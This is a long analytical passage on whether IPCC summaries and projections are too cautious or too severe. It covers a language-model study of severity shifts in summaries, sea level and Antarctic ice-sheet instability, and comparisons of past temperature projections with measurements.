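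Crippa and Bayer call the summaries biased because they treat the authors' draft as close to pure science. That judgement is too harsh, since some comments correct mistakes or restore a detail from the chapters. Even if favouritism explains the whole effect, it would not push the summaries in one direction. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and India had the most authors on this report, and in Interlaken Germany usually asked for stronger text while India often asked for milder text.

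### Scoring the summaries for severity

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to match claims in each Technical Summary with claims in the Summary for Policymakers, and claims in that summary with newspaper articles. This produced about 114,000 pairs from all six assessments and ten American and British news outlets. Three models (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) scored each pair from −2 to +2, according to whether the later text emphasised the mild or the severe end of the range in the earlier one.

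In AR6, for example, the projections of sea level rise by 2100 run from 0.28 to 1.01 metres across the scenarios. The sentences below are invented to show roughly how the scale works:

| Sentence in the later text | Score |
|---|---|
| The sea will rise by at least 0.28 metres | −2 |
| The sea may rise by as little as 0.28 metres, though 1.01 metres is possible | −1 |
| The sea will rise by 0.28 to 1.01 metres | 0 |
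| The sea may rise by as much as 1.01 metres, though 0.28 metres is possible | +1 |
| The sea could rise by up to 1.01 metres | +2 |

According to Pielke, the average score for the step from the Technical Summary to the Summary for Policymakers was between 4% and 13% of the maximum in every assessment, with the peak in AR4. A result of 13% is an average score of 0.26 out of a possible 2, which would result if 26 sentences in every 100 moved up one step and the rest stayed neutral. It does not mean that the summary inflates its numbers by 13%. At 4%, eight sentences in 100 would have to move. Newspapers added a further 5% to 9%, and the results were similar for left-leaning and right-leaning papers.

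The shift is therefore small, and Galiani and colleagues stress that the summaries stay within the IPCC's accepted ranges. A sentence that scores +2 can still be true, and there might be good reason to emphasise how bad things could get in a summary for people who manage risks. Scores from all three models showed a shift in the same direction, though Gemini's were lower. This agreement is reassuring, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

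Galiani and colleagues attribute most of the shift to emphasizing larger effects within the reported ranges, some of it to dropping uncertainty terms, and almost none to selecting worst-case scenarios. Pielke disputes the last point. In the sea level example, the 1.01-metre figure comes from the highest-emissions scenario, so emphasizing the top of the range also emphasizes that scenario.

The study can't show whether governments caused the shift. Scientists draft the Summary for Policymakers and governments then revise it, and the scores cover both steps. AR4 has the largest shift even though China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken its findings. Perhaps scientists wrote a severe draft and governments softened it a little, or other governments pushed harder in the opposite direction. Researchers could find out by scoring the drafts that Mach and colleagues used as well as the approved texts.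 Scoring matched pairs also misses any danger that governments delete from the summary, because nothing is left to compare with the Technical Summary.

### Pielke's conclusion about "least drama"

Pielke concludes that the study "comprehensively refutes" the claim that climate scientists play down their findings, and he applies this to both the least-drama hypothesis and Hansen's argument about reticence. PJ Media's *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026) presented the study to a right-wing readership as proof that the IPCC exaggerates bad news. Pielke, more cautiously, called the findings preliminary because the data were not yet available. No critic seems to have published a detailed reply to the study.

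The study does not refute the least-drama hypothesis, because it compares one text with another and not with what later happened. If a Technical Summary projects a sea level rise of 20 to 60 centimetres, the Summary for Policymakers emphasises the 60, and the sea rises by 80, the summary has leaned towards the severe end and still understated the rise. This may have happened with the TAR, whose summary leaned slightly severe overall, yet the sea rose much faster in the following years than the report had projected.

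Pielke also describes the hypothesis as a claim that scientists understate their findings on purpose, which Brysse and colleagues did not argue. He says exaggeration requires no misconduct or intent, and the same could be true of understatement.

Pielke does have a point about the last stage of the process. If a fear of drama strongly influenced IPCC authors, their summaries for ministers and journalists should lean towards the mild end, because a false alarm would be most embarrassing there. The summaries don't lean that way, which is modest evidence against the hypothesis, at least for that stage. Pielke expects the earlier stages, which the study did not measure, to add more exaggeration, because researchers have relied too much on extreme scenarios.

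Most of the evidence on government approval concerns whether the summaries are conservative in their wording, and it counts against the claim that they are milder than the underlying science. It gives some support to the complaint that approval leaves things out, though the largest known deletions concerned responsibility for emissions and international cooperation. It cannot show whether the central estimates are too low or whether extreme outcomes are given too little probability, because those numbers come from the underlying chapters.

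## Sea level and the ice sheets as the main test case

Critics who say the IPCC's projections are too low usually start with sea level. It is a good test because satellites have measured the height of the ocean since the early 1990s, and the choice of emission scenario barely affects the projections for the first few decades. In AR4 (IPCC, 2007), the lowest and highest scenarios differed by only 2 centimetres by the middle of the century, so if a projection is badly wrong by 2020, wrong assumptions about emissions can't be the main reason.

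### What makes the sea rise

Four processes account for most of the rise in sea level. Water expands as it warms, and glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica melt. The two ice sheets gain ice from snowfall and lose it by melting at the surface. They also flow slowly into the sea, where the ice melts or breaks off as icebergs.

Stefan Rahmstorf, who belonged to the German delegation that helped approve AR4's summary, explained on the blog RealClimate (2007) how the authors had added these up. For A1FI, the scenario with the most warming, their best estimates for about 2095 were:

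| Process | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Thermal expansion | 28 cm |
| Glaciers | 12 cm |
| Ice sheets, snowfall and surface melt | −3 cm |
| Ice sheets, flow into the sea | 3 cm |
| Total | 40 cm |

The third figure is negative because extra snow in Antarctica was expected to outweigh extra melting in Greenland. On balance, the ice sheets added nothing to the best estimate, although Greenland alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. Melting all the glaciers would add only 15 to 37 centimetres, so any rise of several metres would have to come mostly from the ice sheets.

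### Why ice flow is hard to predict

An ice sheet spreads under its own weight. Where it reaches the sea, the ice eventually lifts off the bed and floats, at a boundary called the grounding line. The floating part, an ice shelf, hardly raises the sea when it melts because it already displaces water. But a shelf wedged into a bay or caught on an underwater rise holds back the glaciers behind it, which speed up when the shelf thins or breaks.

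About a third of the Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock that is hundreds to thousands of metres below sea level, according to DeConto and colleagues (2021). In some places the rock slopes down towards the interior. If the grounding line retreats down such a slope, it moves into deeper water, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, which makes the grounding line retreat further. Scientists call this marine ice sheet instability. West Antarctica, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres, is especially vulnerable to it.

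A second mechanism, marine ice cliff instability, is more controversial. Meltwater on a warm ice shelf can fill cracks and split the shelf apart, leaving an ice cliff at the coast. A very tall cliff may be too weak to support its own weight. If it collapses and the bed deepens inland, the next cliff is taller still and collapses too. The ice sheet could then lose ice much faster than through flow alone.

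Including cliff collapse greatly increases projected sea-level rise. In *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (2017), Robert Kopp and colleagues replaced the Antarctic part of an existing set of projections with results from a model that included collapsing cliffs and shelves. Under RCP8.5, the median projected rise by 2100 increased from 79 to 146 centimetres.

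Even if they leave out the collapse of ice cliffs, modellers need to know the shape of the rock under kilometres of ice, how easily the ice slides over it, and how much warm seawater gets under the ice shelves. They have detailed measurements for only a few decades, while an ice sheet can take centuries to respond. In the years before AR4, parts of West Antarctica changed much faster than the models had simulated. Some experts regarded this as natural variation over a decade or so, but many others changed their minds about how stable the ice sheet was.

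### How AR4 treated West Antarctica

AR4's authors had inherited a reassuring view. In the TAR, the IPCC had judged West Antarctica stable until 2100 and given a very uncertain upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate afterwards. The new observations undermined that view but did not supply a replacement. Brysse and colleagues describe four options that the authors had:

1. Use the existing ice sheet models and warn readers about their flaws.
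2. Make several simpler estimates and publish them all, with comments on how credible each was.
3. Publish a total without future changes in ice flow, and call it a probable lower bound.
4. Publish a total for the processes they could calculate, plus a small constant amount for ice flow.

They chose the fourth option and added a constant 0.32 millimetres a year, their estimate of how much the recent acceleration of the ice had contributed to sea level rise between 1993 and 2003. Over 110 years this comes to about 3.5 centimetres. With it included, the projected rise was 0.18 to 0.59 metres across all the scenarios. That range covered 5–95% of the spread of model results, but they said they could not assess its likelihood as they had done for temperature.

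AR4's chapter also considered two alternatives. If the recent acceleration faded over the coming decades, the rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If it grew in proportion to global warming, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. The summary included the second figure, adding that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that the authors could give neither a best estimate nor an upper bound.

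Many newspapers reported that the IPCC had cut its maximum from 88 centimetres in the TAR to 59 in AR4, but the two numbers were not comparable. The 88 included an allowance for uncertainty about ice on land, ran to 2100 instead of the 2090s, and came from a wider confidence interval. AR4 states that the TAR would have had similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way.

### The authors' defence and their critics

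AR4's authors mainly argue that they lacked a sound basis for a number, because the models were unreliable and much of the literature on simpler estimates had not yet passed peer review. They had also told readers about the gap. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired Working Group I, and other scientists made this argument in *Science* in 2008. According to Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, AR4 had stated that there was no consensus on how much the fast processes could add.

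Critics objected that the authors had given too little weight to evidence that didn't come from models, and that the published range made the expected rise look smaller than it was likely to be. They did not claim that the authors had hidden anything. Rahmstorf thought the constant for ice flow had no scientific basis, since the flow had sped up recently and was bound to change again. The German delegation proposed removing the constant from the table, which would have lowered the range slightly but let readers see exactly what was missing. No other delegation supported the idea, and the authors objected partly because they couldn't recalculate the numbers quickly.

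Rahmstorf also complained that the models underestimated past sea level rise. They gave an average of 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003, while the measured rise was 1.8. According to the chapter itself, the incomplete explanation of the past rise might mean the projections were too low, but the German delegation tried and failed to get the mismatch into the summary. Rahmstorf's other complaint was that the sea level range left out the extra warming that would result if land and oceans absorbed less carbon. AR4's temperature projections went up to 6.4°C, but its sea level range only covered warming of up to 5.2°C. He estimated that including the extra warming would raise the top of the range by about 15 centimetres, and concluded that a rise of more than a metre was possible.

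The authors' alternatives support the critics. The authors could not say how likely each was, but one lowered the projection by 2 centimetres and the other raised its upper end by 10 to 20 centimetres. Because the effects are so lopsided, omitting them makes the projection conservative about the upper tail, even if everyone discloses the omission. The third option, calling the range a probable lower bound, would have been just as rigorous and might have prevented the headlines.

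The reasons for the choice are harder to establish. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012), by three of the four researchers behind the least-drama hypothesis, draws on interviews with the people involved. It concludes that new data were the main cause, but that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. None of the people interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, which counts against the suggestion, made by Oppenheimer and others in 2007, that the drive for consensus was to blame. AR4 also included a wide and divergent spread of estimates for climate sensitivity, so the IPCC's rules did not prevent it from doing the same for ice.

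The climate scientist Judith Curry, who has often criticised the IPCC for overconfidence, reprinted long passages of that study in a blog post, *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012). Curry found no misconduct by the scientists, but thought that the TAR had been overconfident and that AR4 had failed to explain clearly why the assessment had changed. Curry would have preferred the full range of plausible scenarios, including rough calculations, with a verbal rating of likelihood where possible. Critics who think the IPCC is too cautious want much the same remedy.

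### The ranges from 1990 to 2021

In its First Assessment Report, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise about 65 centimetres by 2100 if emissions continued unchecked. The Second Assessment Report lowered the best estimate to about 50 centimetres, with a range of 15 to 95. In *IPCC Second Scientific Assessment*, Warrick, Le Provost and colleagues attributed the reduction mainly to lower temperature projections. The Third Assessment Report gave a range of 9 to 88 centimetres across all its scenarios.

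The next three reports used different scenarios, baselines and definitions, so the table gives these with each range:

| Report | Scenario | Rise | Period | Status of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR4 | B1 (low) | 0.18–0.38 m | 1980–1999 to 2090–2099 | 5–95% of models, no likelihood |
| AR4 | A1B (middle) | 0.21–0.48 m | Same | Same |
| AR4 | A1FI (high) | 0.26–0.59 m | Same | Same |
| AR5 | RCP2.6 | 0.26–0.55 m | 1986–2005 to 2081–2100 | Likely, medium confidence |
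| AR5 | RCP4.5 | 0.32–0.63 m | Same | Same |
| AR5 | RCP8.5 | 0.45–0.82 m | Same | Same |
| AR5 | RCP8.5 | 0.52–0.98 m | 1986–2005 to 2100 | Same |
| AR6 | SSP1-1.9 | 0.28–0.55 m | 1995–2014 to 2100 | Likely, medium confidence |
| AR6 | SSP2-4.5 | 0.44–0.76 m | Same | Same |
| AR6 | SSP5-8.5 | 0.63–1.01 m | Same | Same |

Projected sea level rise increased most between AR4 and AR5, when AR5 included future changes in ice flow. The different scenarios and periods explain some of the increase, but a planner who treated AR4's 59 centimetres as the ceiling in 2007 would have found it inside AR5's likely range for RCP4.5 six years later.

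The change from AR5 to AR6 was much smaller. For the highest scenario, the bottom of the range rose by 11 centimetres and the top by 3. Both increases would be about 3 centimetres larger if the reports used the same baseline, because AR6's is later. Slangen, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of 21st century sea-level projections from IPCC AR5 to AR6*, found good agreement between the medians of the two reports, so AR5's central estimate was about right when judged by AR6.

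Semi-empirical models skip the physics of each glacier and ice sheet and use past records to estimate how fast the sea rises for a given amount of warming. Rahmstorf (2010) argued for this approach, pointing out that the rate of sea level rise had roughly tripled during the twentieth century as the world warmed by 0.8°C. Some of these projections were about twice as high as those from physical models. AR5's summary (Alexander et al.) reported this but gave the projections low confidence because scientists did not agree on their reliability. The doubts were reasonable, but a formula fitted to past records could err in either direction. It would miss an ice-sheet instability that has not started yet, and it may overestimate future melting from glaciers that will soon have little ice left.

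### Collapse in AR5 and AR6

In AR5's summary, Alexander and colleagues wrote that only the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet resting on rock below sea level could push sea-level rise substantially above the likely range this century. They had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre by 2100, but they gave no probability for the collapse.

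This statement is easy to misread. The likely range for RCP8.5 ends at 0.98 metres but, as with AR5's temperature ranges, "likely" leaves roughly a 17% chance of a higher value. Readers who see that "only" a collapse could raise the sea far beyond the range may treat 0.98 metres as a firm limit unless the ice sheet collapses. If "several tenths" means three to five, a collapse would bring the total to roughly 1.3 to 1.5 metres, which readers had to work out for themselves.

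AR6 dealt with the same problem by adding a line to the graph. It treated the future of the ice sheets as a case of "deep uncertainty", in which experts don't know or can't agree on the right models or probabilities. Its main projections used medium-confidence methods. A second, low-confidence set included processes such as cliff collapse and estimates on which there was less agreement.

The dashed curve in AR6's graph comes from this second set. It shows the 83rd percentile under SSP5-8.5, according to the graph's notes, and is not part of any likely range. It reaches about 1.6 metres by 2100, compared with 1.01 metres at the top of the likely range. In the accompanying text, AR6 says that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

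Unlike AR4's table, the curve shows ministers a bad outcome. But a hasty reader could wrongly take "83rd percentile" to mean that there is a 17% chance of more than 1.6 metres. The percentile describes the results of methods that the IPCC did not trust enough to give odds, under a scenario that may never happen.

### How the projections compare with measurements

The case that the IPCC underestimated sea level rise began in 2007, when Rahmstorf and colleagues found that the Third Assessment Report's projection of less than 2 millimetres a year was too low. In 2012, Rahmstorf and others repeated the comparison with newer data and included the Fourth Assessment Report. They found that the sea was rising 3.2 millimetres a year, about 60% faster than the best estimate of 2 millimetres.

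Later work makes the gap look smaller. Scientists corrected for drift in the early satellite instruments and found that the rise was accelerating, so it must have been slower in the 1990s than its average over the whole record. Nauels, Möller and colleagues cite an average of 3.4 millimetres a year since 1993 in *Sea Level Emulator Intercomparison Project (SLEIP) Phase 1*, a preprint of September 2026. In *Reconciling global mean and regional sea level change in projections and observations*, Wang, Church and colleagues (2021) estimated from one satellite record that the speed increased by about 0.07 millimetres a year each year. If that is right, the average for 1993 to 2006 was only about 2.7 millimetres a year. This rough calculation suggests that the sea rose perhaps 40% faster than the TAR's models projected, rather than the 80% that Rahmstorf gave in 2010.

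AR4 compares badly on a different measure, the rate of sea level rise. For the middle scenario, A1B, its central estimate was that the sea would be rising by 3.8 millimetres a year in the 2090s. Nauels and colleagues cite a measured rate of 3.84 millimetres a year since 2018, with an uncertainty range of 3.01 to 4.67. The sea may therefore already be rising as fast as AR4 projected for the 2090s. The measurements cover only a few years, and AR4 warned that natural swings could change the rate in any decade by about 1 millimetre a year. Even so, the measured rate would have to fall, or at least stop increasing, for that projection to come true.

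The older Second Assessment Report, published in 1996, was more accurate. Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared its projections with three decades of satellite data in a 2025 paper, summarised in Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The report's most likely value was a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, and the sea rose by 9. But the ice sheets contributed more than 2 centimetres above what the report had projected for them.

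These figures imply that another part of the projection was too high:

| Part of the 1996 projection | Error |
|---|---|
| Ice sheets | More than 2 cm too low |
| Everything else combined | About 1 cm too high |
| Total | About 1 cm too low |

The second row is the difference between the other two. Törnqvist was right to be amazed that the crude models of the time were off by only about 1 centimetre in 9. But this was partly luck, because one error cancelled about half of the other.

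Offsetting errors matter because they may not keep offsetting each other. Suppose, in a made-up example, that the ice sheets' contribution to sea level is 2 centimetres above the projection after 30 years and 8 centimetres above it after 60, while an error in the opposite direction grows steadily from 1 centimetre to 2. The projected total is then too low by 1 centimetre after 30 years and by 6 after 60. Someone who checked only the total after 30 years would have little reason to expect the larger error later.

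The 1996 result also complicates the idea that the IPCC grew more cautious over time. The SAR projected total sea level rise more accurately than the TAR did five years later, even though scientists had learned more in between. Both reports had much the same gap in their treatment of ice, and Warrick and colleagues had judged it unlikely that a West Antarctic collapse would cause a major rise before 2100.

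### AR5 against the satellites

AR5's sea level projections start in 2007 and have so far matched measurements closely. Wang and colleagues found measured rates of 3.8 to 4.0 millimetres a year for 2007 to 2018, almost identical to the projected rates. Slangen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the same period. John Church, who co-led AR5's sea level chapter, worked on both studies, but the satellite records are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

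Agreement on the global average could hide large regional errors. Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, therefore compared maps of projected and measured rise for 2007 to 2022. They first filtered out natural variations such as El Niño, which can raise or lower the sea in one region for years. The filtered measurements agreed with the projections, within a 90% confidence interval, across 96% of the ocean area. The projected global average was slightly too high, at 4.0 millimetres a year compared with a measured 3.7. The projections also tended to overestimate the rise from melting ice and other water added to the ocean.

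This is the reverse of the error in the SAR, and it is evidence against the claim that the IPCC always underestimates ice loss. The 96% is less decisive than it sounds, because Camargo and colleagues chose, from three filters, the one that brought the measurements closest to the projections, which favoured agreement. Wide intervals also make agreement more likely.

None of these comparisons can test AR5's statement about collapse, because most of the sea level rise from a collapse would come after 2050. A correct projection for 2022 is compatible with a collapse that adds several tenths of a metre or one that adds much more. Wang and colleagues express the same reservation about the ice sheets late in the century. The measured acceleration was closest to what AR5 projected for RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, but the uncertainty was too large to exclude RCP2.6.

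### Whether today's high-end estimates are too low or too high

Researchers outside the IPCC have often published higher projections of sea-level rise. In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), Garner and colleagues collected projections going back decades and found that many studies of high-emission scenarios projected much more than a metre by 2100, mostly above the IPCC's upper estimates. They suggested several reasons, including the IPCC's preference for models that may respond too weakly to warming and the caution that comes with having many authors. However, the top of an IPCC likely range is roughly an 83rd percentile, so a study that reports the 95th percentile of the same distribution will give a higher number.

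Those who think current estimates are too low can point to the period between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, when the world was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, similar to today. Chris Stokes and colleagues note in *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) that the sea was then probably several metres higher than now, although there was much less carbon dioxide in the air. This is strong evidence that the ice sheets can shrink a great deal at such temperatures. It is weaker evidence of how much they will shrink by 2100, because that warm period lasted thousands of years and the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently.

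In April 2026, a paper in a Royal Society journal warned that ice sheet models fail to capture some processes and may understate sea level rise. *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (Klein and Pearson, 2026) summarised the paper for the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, which campaigns for emission cuts. According to the summary, governments may have to plan for at least a metre of rise this century unless they adopt policies that achieve the lowest emission scenarios, and more than 2 metres is a real possibility. The paper also urged the IPCC to keep such extremes in AR7's Summary for Policymakers. This is advice about planning for risk, so a much smaller rise would not show that it was wrong.

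The best evidence that the high end is too high concerns ice cliffs. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024) describes a Dartmouth-led study of the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica. The researchers used detailed models to simulate the loss of the glacier's ice shelf. In the simulations, the ice behind the shelf sped up and thinned, which kept the cliff from growing tall enough to set off a chain of collapses, so they judged a rapid collapse this century highly unlikely. If they are right, AR6's dashed curve has less support. But they tested only one mechanism at one glacier, and Thwaites can still retreat down its sloping bed without cliff collapse.

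The latest comparison of methods shows that researchers have settled little of this. Nauels and colleagues ran 13 versions of simplified sea level models to 2300 with the same warming. Under SSP2-4.5, which researchers have used as a stand-in for current policies, the median projections of sea level rise averaged 2.08 metres. The lowest 17th percentile of any version was 0.97 metres, and the highest 83rd percentile was 11 metres. Results for thermal expansion and glaciers were mostly similar, partly because the modellers had calibrated the models on the same data. Antarctica was the largest source of uncertainty.

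## How projections of temperature and sea ice have compared with measurements

The IPCC's first report projected too much warming and its second too little, while later reports have been closer to the measurements so far. Temperature projections are harder to evaluate than sea level projections because wrong assumptions about emissions affect temperature sooner.

### How to grade a projection

A temperature projection can be wrong because emissions are higher or lower than assumed, or because the climate responds differently than it does in the models. It can also look wrong for a decade or longer because of natural swings such as El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of a cycle in the tropical Pacific. Only an error in the modeled response counts against the climate models.

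Modellers tune some models to match past warming, as the IPCC notes in a comparison of the AR5 and AR6 generations, so a good match with the past is weak evidence that a model is accurate. A fair test uses temperatures that the modellers could not have known. *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's AR6 physical science volume, includes a figure showing that the choice of baseline also matters. If a projection and the measurements are aligned in an unusually cold year, later measurements will look too warm compared with the projection.

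*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough test. It graded 14 projections from research papers published between 1970 and 1993, and one from each of the IPCC's first three assessment reports. Each was compared with measurements from the projection's publication until 2017, or until the projection ended.

They first compared the rates of warming. Then they corrected for wrong assumptions about emissions by comparing how much warming went with a given increase in human-caused forcing:

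implied transient climate response = 3.7 × warming ÷ increase in forcing

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre. If the world warms by 0.5°C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied response to a doubling is 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85°C. A model with sound physics should produce roughly the right figure even if its emissions assumptions were far off.

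Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. They also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a projection that does no better than assuming no warming.

### The First Assessment Report as an example

The FAR's projection scored 0.63 on temperature alone. That corresponds to an error of about 37%, so the report projected roughly 1.37 times the warming that occurred between 1990 and 2017. But the forcing in its scenario rose 55% faster than the real forcing. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the error in the climate's response:

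| Quantity | FAR's projection, with the measured value as 1 |
|---|---|
| Warming | 1.37 |
| Increase in forcing | 1.55 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 0.88 |

The FAR projected too much warming because its scenario had too much forcing. Its simulated climate was, if anything, not quite sensitive enough. The published score after the correction is 0.86, which fits this rough calculation. Both scores are uncertain, and the FAR's projection was consistent with the measurements on both tests.

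The result also depends on the period compared. In 2013, after a decade of slow warming, Pielke estimated that the world had warmed about half as fast as the FAR predicted. By 2017 the figure was closer to three quarters.

The correction for forcing can make a projection look more accurate than it was. Zaragoza Comendador (2020) pointed out on Judith Curry's blog that carbon dioxide rose about 25% more in the FAR's business-as-usual scenario than in reality between 1990 and 2018. The scenario also had too much methane and too much of the gases regulated by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Climate scientists aren't expected to foresee how governments will tighten a treaty, but the amount of carbon dioxide in the air also depends on how much the land and oceans absorb, and misjudging that absorption is a scientific error.

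McKitrick (2020), an economist who often criticises climate models, argued that Hausfather and colleagues had specified their main regression incorrectly. He said a better version would help explain why a 2018 paper by Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry had found models inconsistent with observations.

### Results for the other projections

On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements, four projected too much warming and three projected too little. After the correction for forcing, 14 were consistent. Hausfather and colleagues found no evidence that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming, which counts against the claim that central estimates of temperature are usually too low.

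Some of the projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every human influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled.

The IPCC's own projections had these scores, with uncertainty ranges in brackets:

| Report | Period | Temperature alone | Corrected for forcing |
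|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | 1990–2017 | 0.63 (0.29–0.87) | 0.86 (0.68–0.99) |
| SAR | 1995–2017 | 0.73 (0.58–0.95) | 0.66 (0.49–0.91) |
| TAR | 2001–2017 | 0.81 (0.15–0.98) | 0.76 (−0.13–0.98) |
| AR4 | 2007–2017 | 0.56 (0.35–0.92) | 0.60 (0.37–0.93) |

The ranges for the TAR and AR4 are so wide that their scores provide little information. Hausfather and colleagues left AR4 out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to separate the trend from natural swings.

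How closely the SAR's projection matches measurements depends on the end date. The SAR projected warming of 0.14°C per decade from 1990 to 2012, and Skeptical Science put the measured rate at 0.15°C. But those years included the slow warming of the early twenty-first century. AR6 later put the rate for 1980 to 2020 at 0.19°C per decade, which makes the SAR's rate about a quarter too low. The gap remains after correcting for forcing, so the SAR's climate response was probably too weak.

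The fairest test of AR5 is its near-term projection. According to Climate Lab Book's *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations*, AR5 projected with medium confidence that 2016–2035 would likely be 0.3 to 0.7°C warmer than 1986–2005. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of AR6's main measurements, puts the average for 2016–2025, the first half of that period, at 1.26°C above the late nineteenth century. AR5 put its 1986–2005 baseline at 0.61°C above the late nineteenth century, which leaves 0.65°C of warming since the baseline. This is probably a little too high, because scientists have since revised the older records.

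If the next decade is another 0.27°C warmer, in line with the current rate of human-caused warming, the average warming for the whole period will be nearly 0.8°C, or about 0.7°C after allowing for the revised records. That is the top of AR5's range, so the range may prove slightly too low, though a cool decade could still prevent that.

### Why AR6 did not simply average its models

AR6 drew on a new generation of models, known as CMIP6. Many of them simulated faster warming than was measured, mainly because of how they represented clouds. In many of the models, low clouds outside the tropics shrink or reflect less sunlight as the world warms, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight and warms further. The models' transient climate response ranged from 1.3 to 3°C, and their average was higher than that of the models used for AR5.

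A plain average of the model projections would have given the fastest-warming models as much weight as the rest. Before AR6, a writer on RealClimate argued that official projections would have to screen out models whose climate sensitivity was outside the range supported by other evidence. AR6 took a similar approach, combining model projections, adjusted to fit observed warming, with a simple model set to match its own assessment of climate sensitivity. For SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario, this gave a best estimate of 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C.

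AR6's very likely range for the transient climate response was 1.2 to 2.4°C, with a best estimate of 1.8°C, which corrected the models downward. The IPCC had good reason to distrust the models that warmed fastest, because they did not fit the temperature record. The same report also raised the bottom of the likely range for climate sensitivity by 1°C, so the downward correction is not a clear example of scientists resisting dramatic results.

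### Whether warming has sped up

In March 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported that the world had warmed by about 0.35°C per decade since 2015. They removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and changes in the sun from the temperature record, and three statistical methods then showed a significant acceleration in warming. The two had used a similar approach in 2011 and found no acceleration.

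Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considered the methods generally sound but pointed out that nobody can yet detect an acceleration in the unadjusted record, where natural swings could be hiding one. Foster and Rahmstorf can remove those swings only approximately, and their tests did not allow for errors in the removal.

Even if the acceleration is real, the models may have projected it. Lenssen took the AR6 models with a likely transient climate response and found that their average warming rate rose from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025. Aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so their cooling effect weakens as countries clean up their air. The models used scenarios drawn up years earlier, which did not exactly reflect China's rapid cuts in pollution or the new limits on sulphur in ship fuel.

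Piers Forster and colleagues used the three methods from AR6 to estimate that human-caused warming was 0.27°C per decade for 2016–2025. They attributed most of the acceleration since the 2000s to falling aerosol emissions, though carbon dioxide still contributed the most to the rate of warming. Aerosol emissions have recently been falling more slowly, which has slightly reduced the rate of human-caused warming.

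| Estimate | Period | Warming per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, as assessed in AR6 | 1980–2020 | 0.19°C |
| Measured, Forster and colleagues | 2016–2025 | 0.30°C |
| Human-caused, Forster and colleagues | 2016–2025 | 0.27°C (0.2–0.4°C) |
| Adjusted record, Foster and Rahmstorf | Since 2015 | About 0.35°C |
| Screened AR6 models, Lenssen | 2013–2025 | 0.30°C |
| AR6's projection for SSP2-4.5 | 2001–2020 to 2021–2040 | 0.16–0.36°C |

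These estimates disagree less than the news coverage suggested. Foster and Rahmstorf's rate is within the uncertainty range that Forster and colleagues gave, and both estimates are within AR6's projected range. Foster wrote in a comment on Lenssen's article that almost everybody had expected faster warming, and that nobody he knew still believed in the old rate of just under 0.2°C per decade. So the acceleration is poor evidence that AR6 underestimated warming, although the recent rate is in the upper part of its range. Another decade of warming at 0.35°C per decade would be much stronger evidence.

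### The Earth's energy imbalance

Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it radiates to space. About 90% of the surplus warms the ocean. The imbalance matters because it affects how much the surface will warm later and varies less than surface temperature when the ocean moves heat around.

AR6 put Earth's energy imbalance at 0.79 watts per square metre for 2006–2018, with a very likely range of 0.52 to 1.06. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.12 for 2013–2025. *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*, a Carbon Brief guest post by Forster, Rosen and colleagues (2026), describes this as an increase of about 40%. Part of that increase comes from better data, which raised the estimate for 2006–2018 to 0.87. From that figure, the increase is about 29%, which is still large for two periods that overlap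 by six years.

Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues found in 2025 that Earth's energy imbalance is almost double what climate models predicted, according to a summary in the Earth science magazine Eos. The likely cause is that the Earth now reflects less sunlight. The models may misrepresent the effects of aerosols or the pattern of warming across the ocean surface.

The excess could mean that the forcing is stronger than scientists thought, or that the planet sheds less extra heat for each degree of warming. Either would probably bring more warming. *Constraints on climate change stabilization based on observations of Earth's energy imbalance* combines the imbalance with surface temperatures to adjust the models' projections. Even with low emissions, the rate at which the Earth gains heat is very unlikely to start falling before the early 2040s, more than ten years later than in the unadjusted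 projections.

### The case for the faster-warming models

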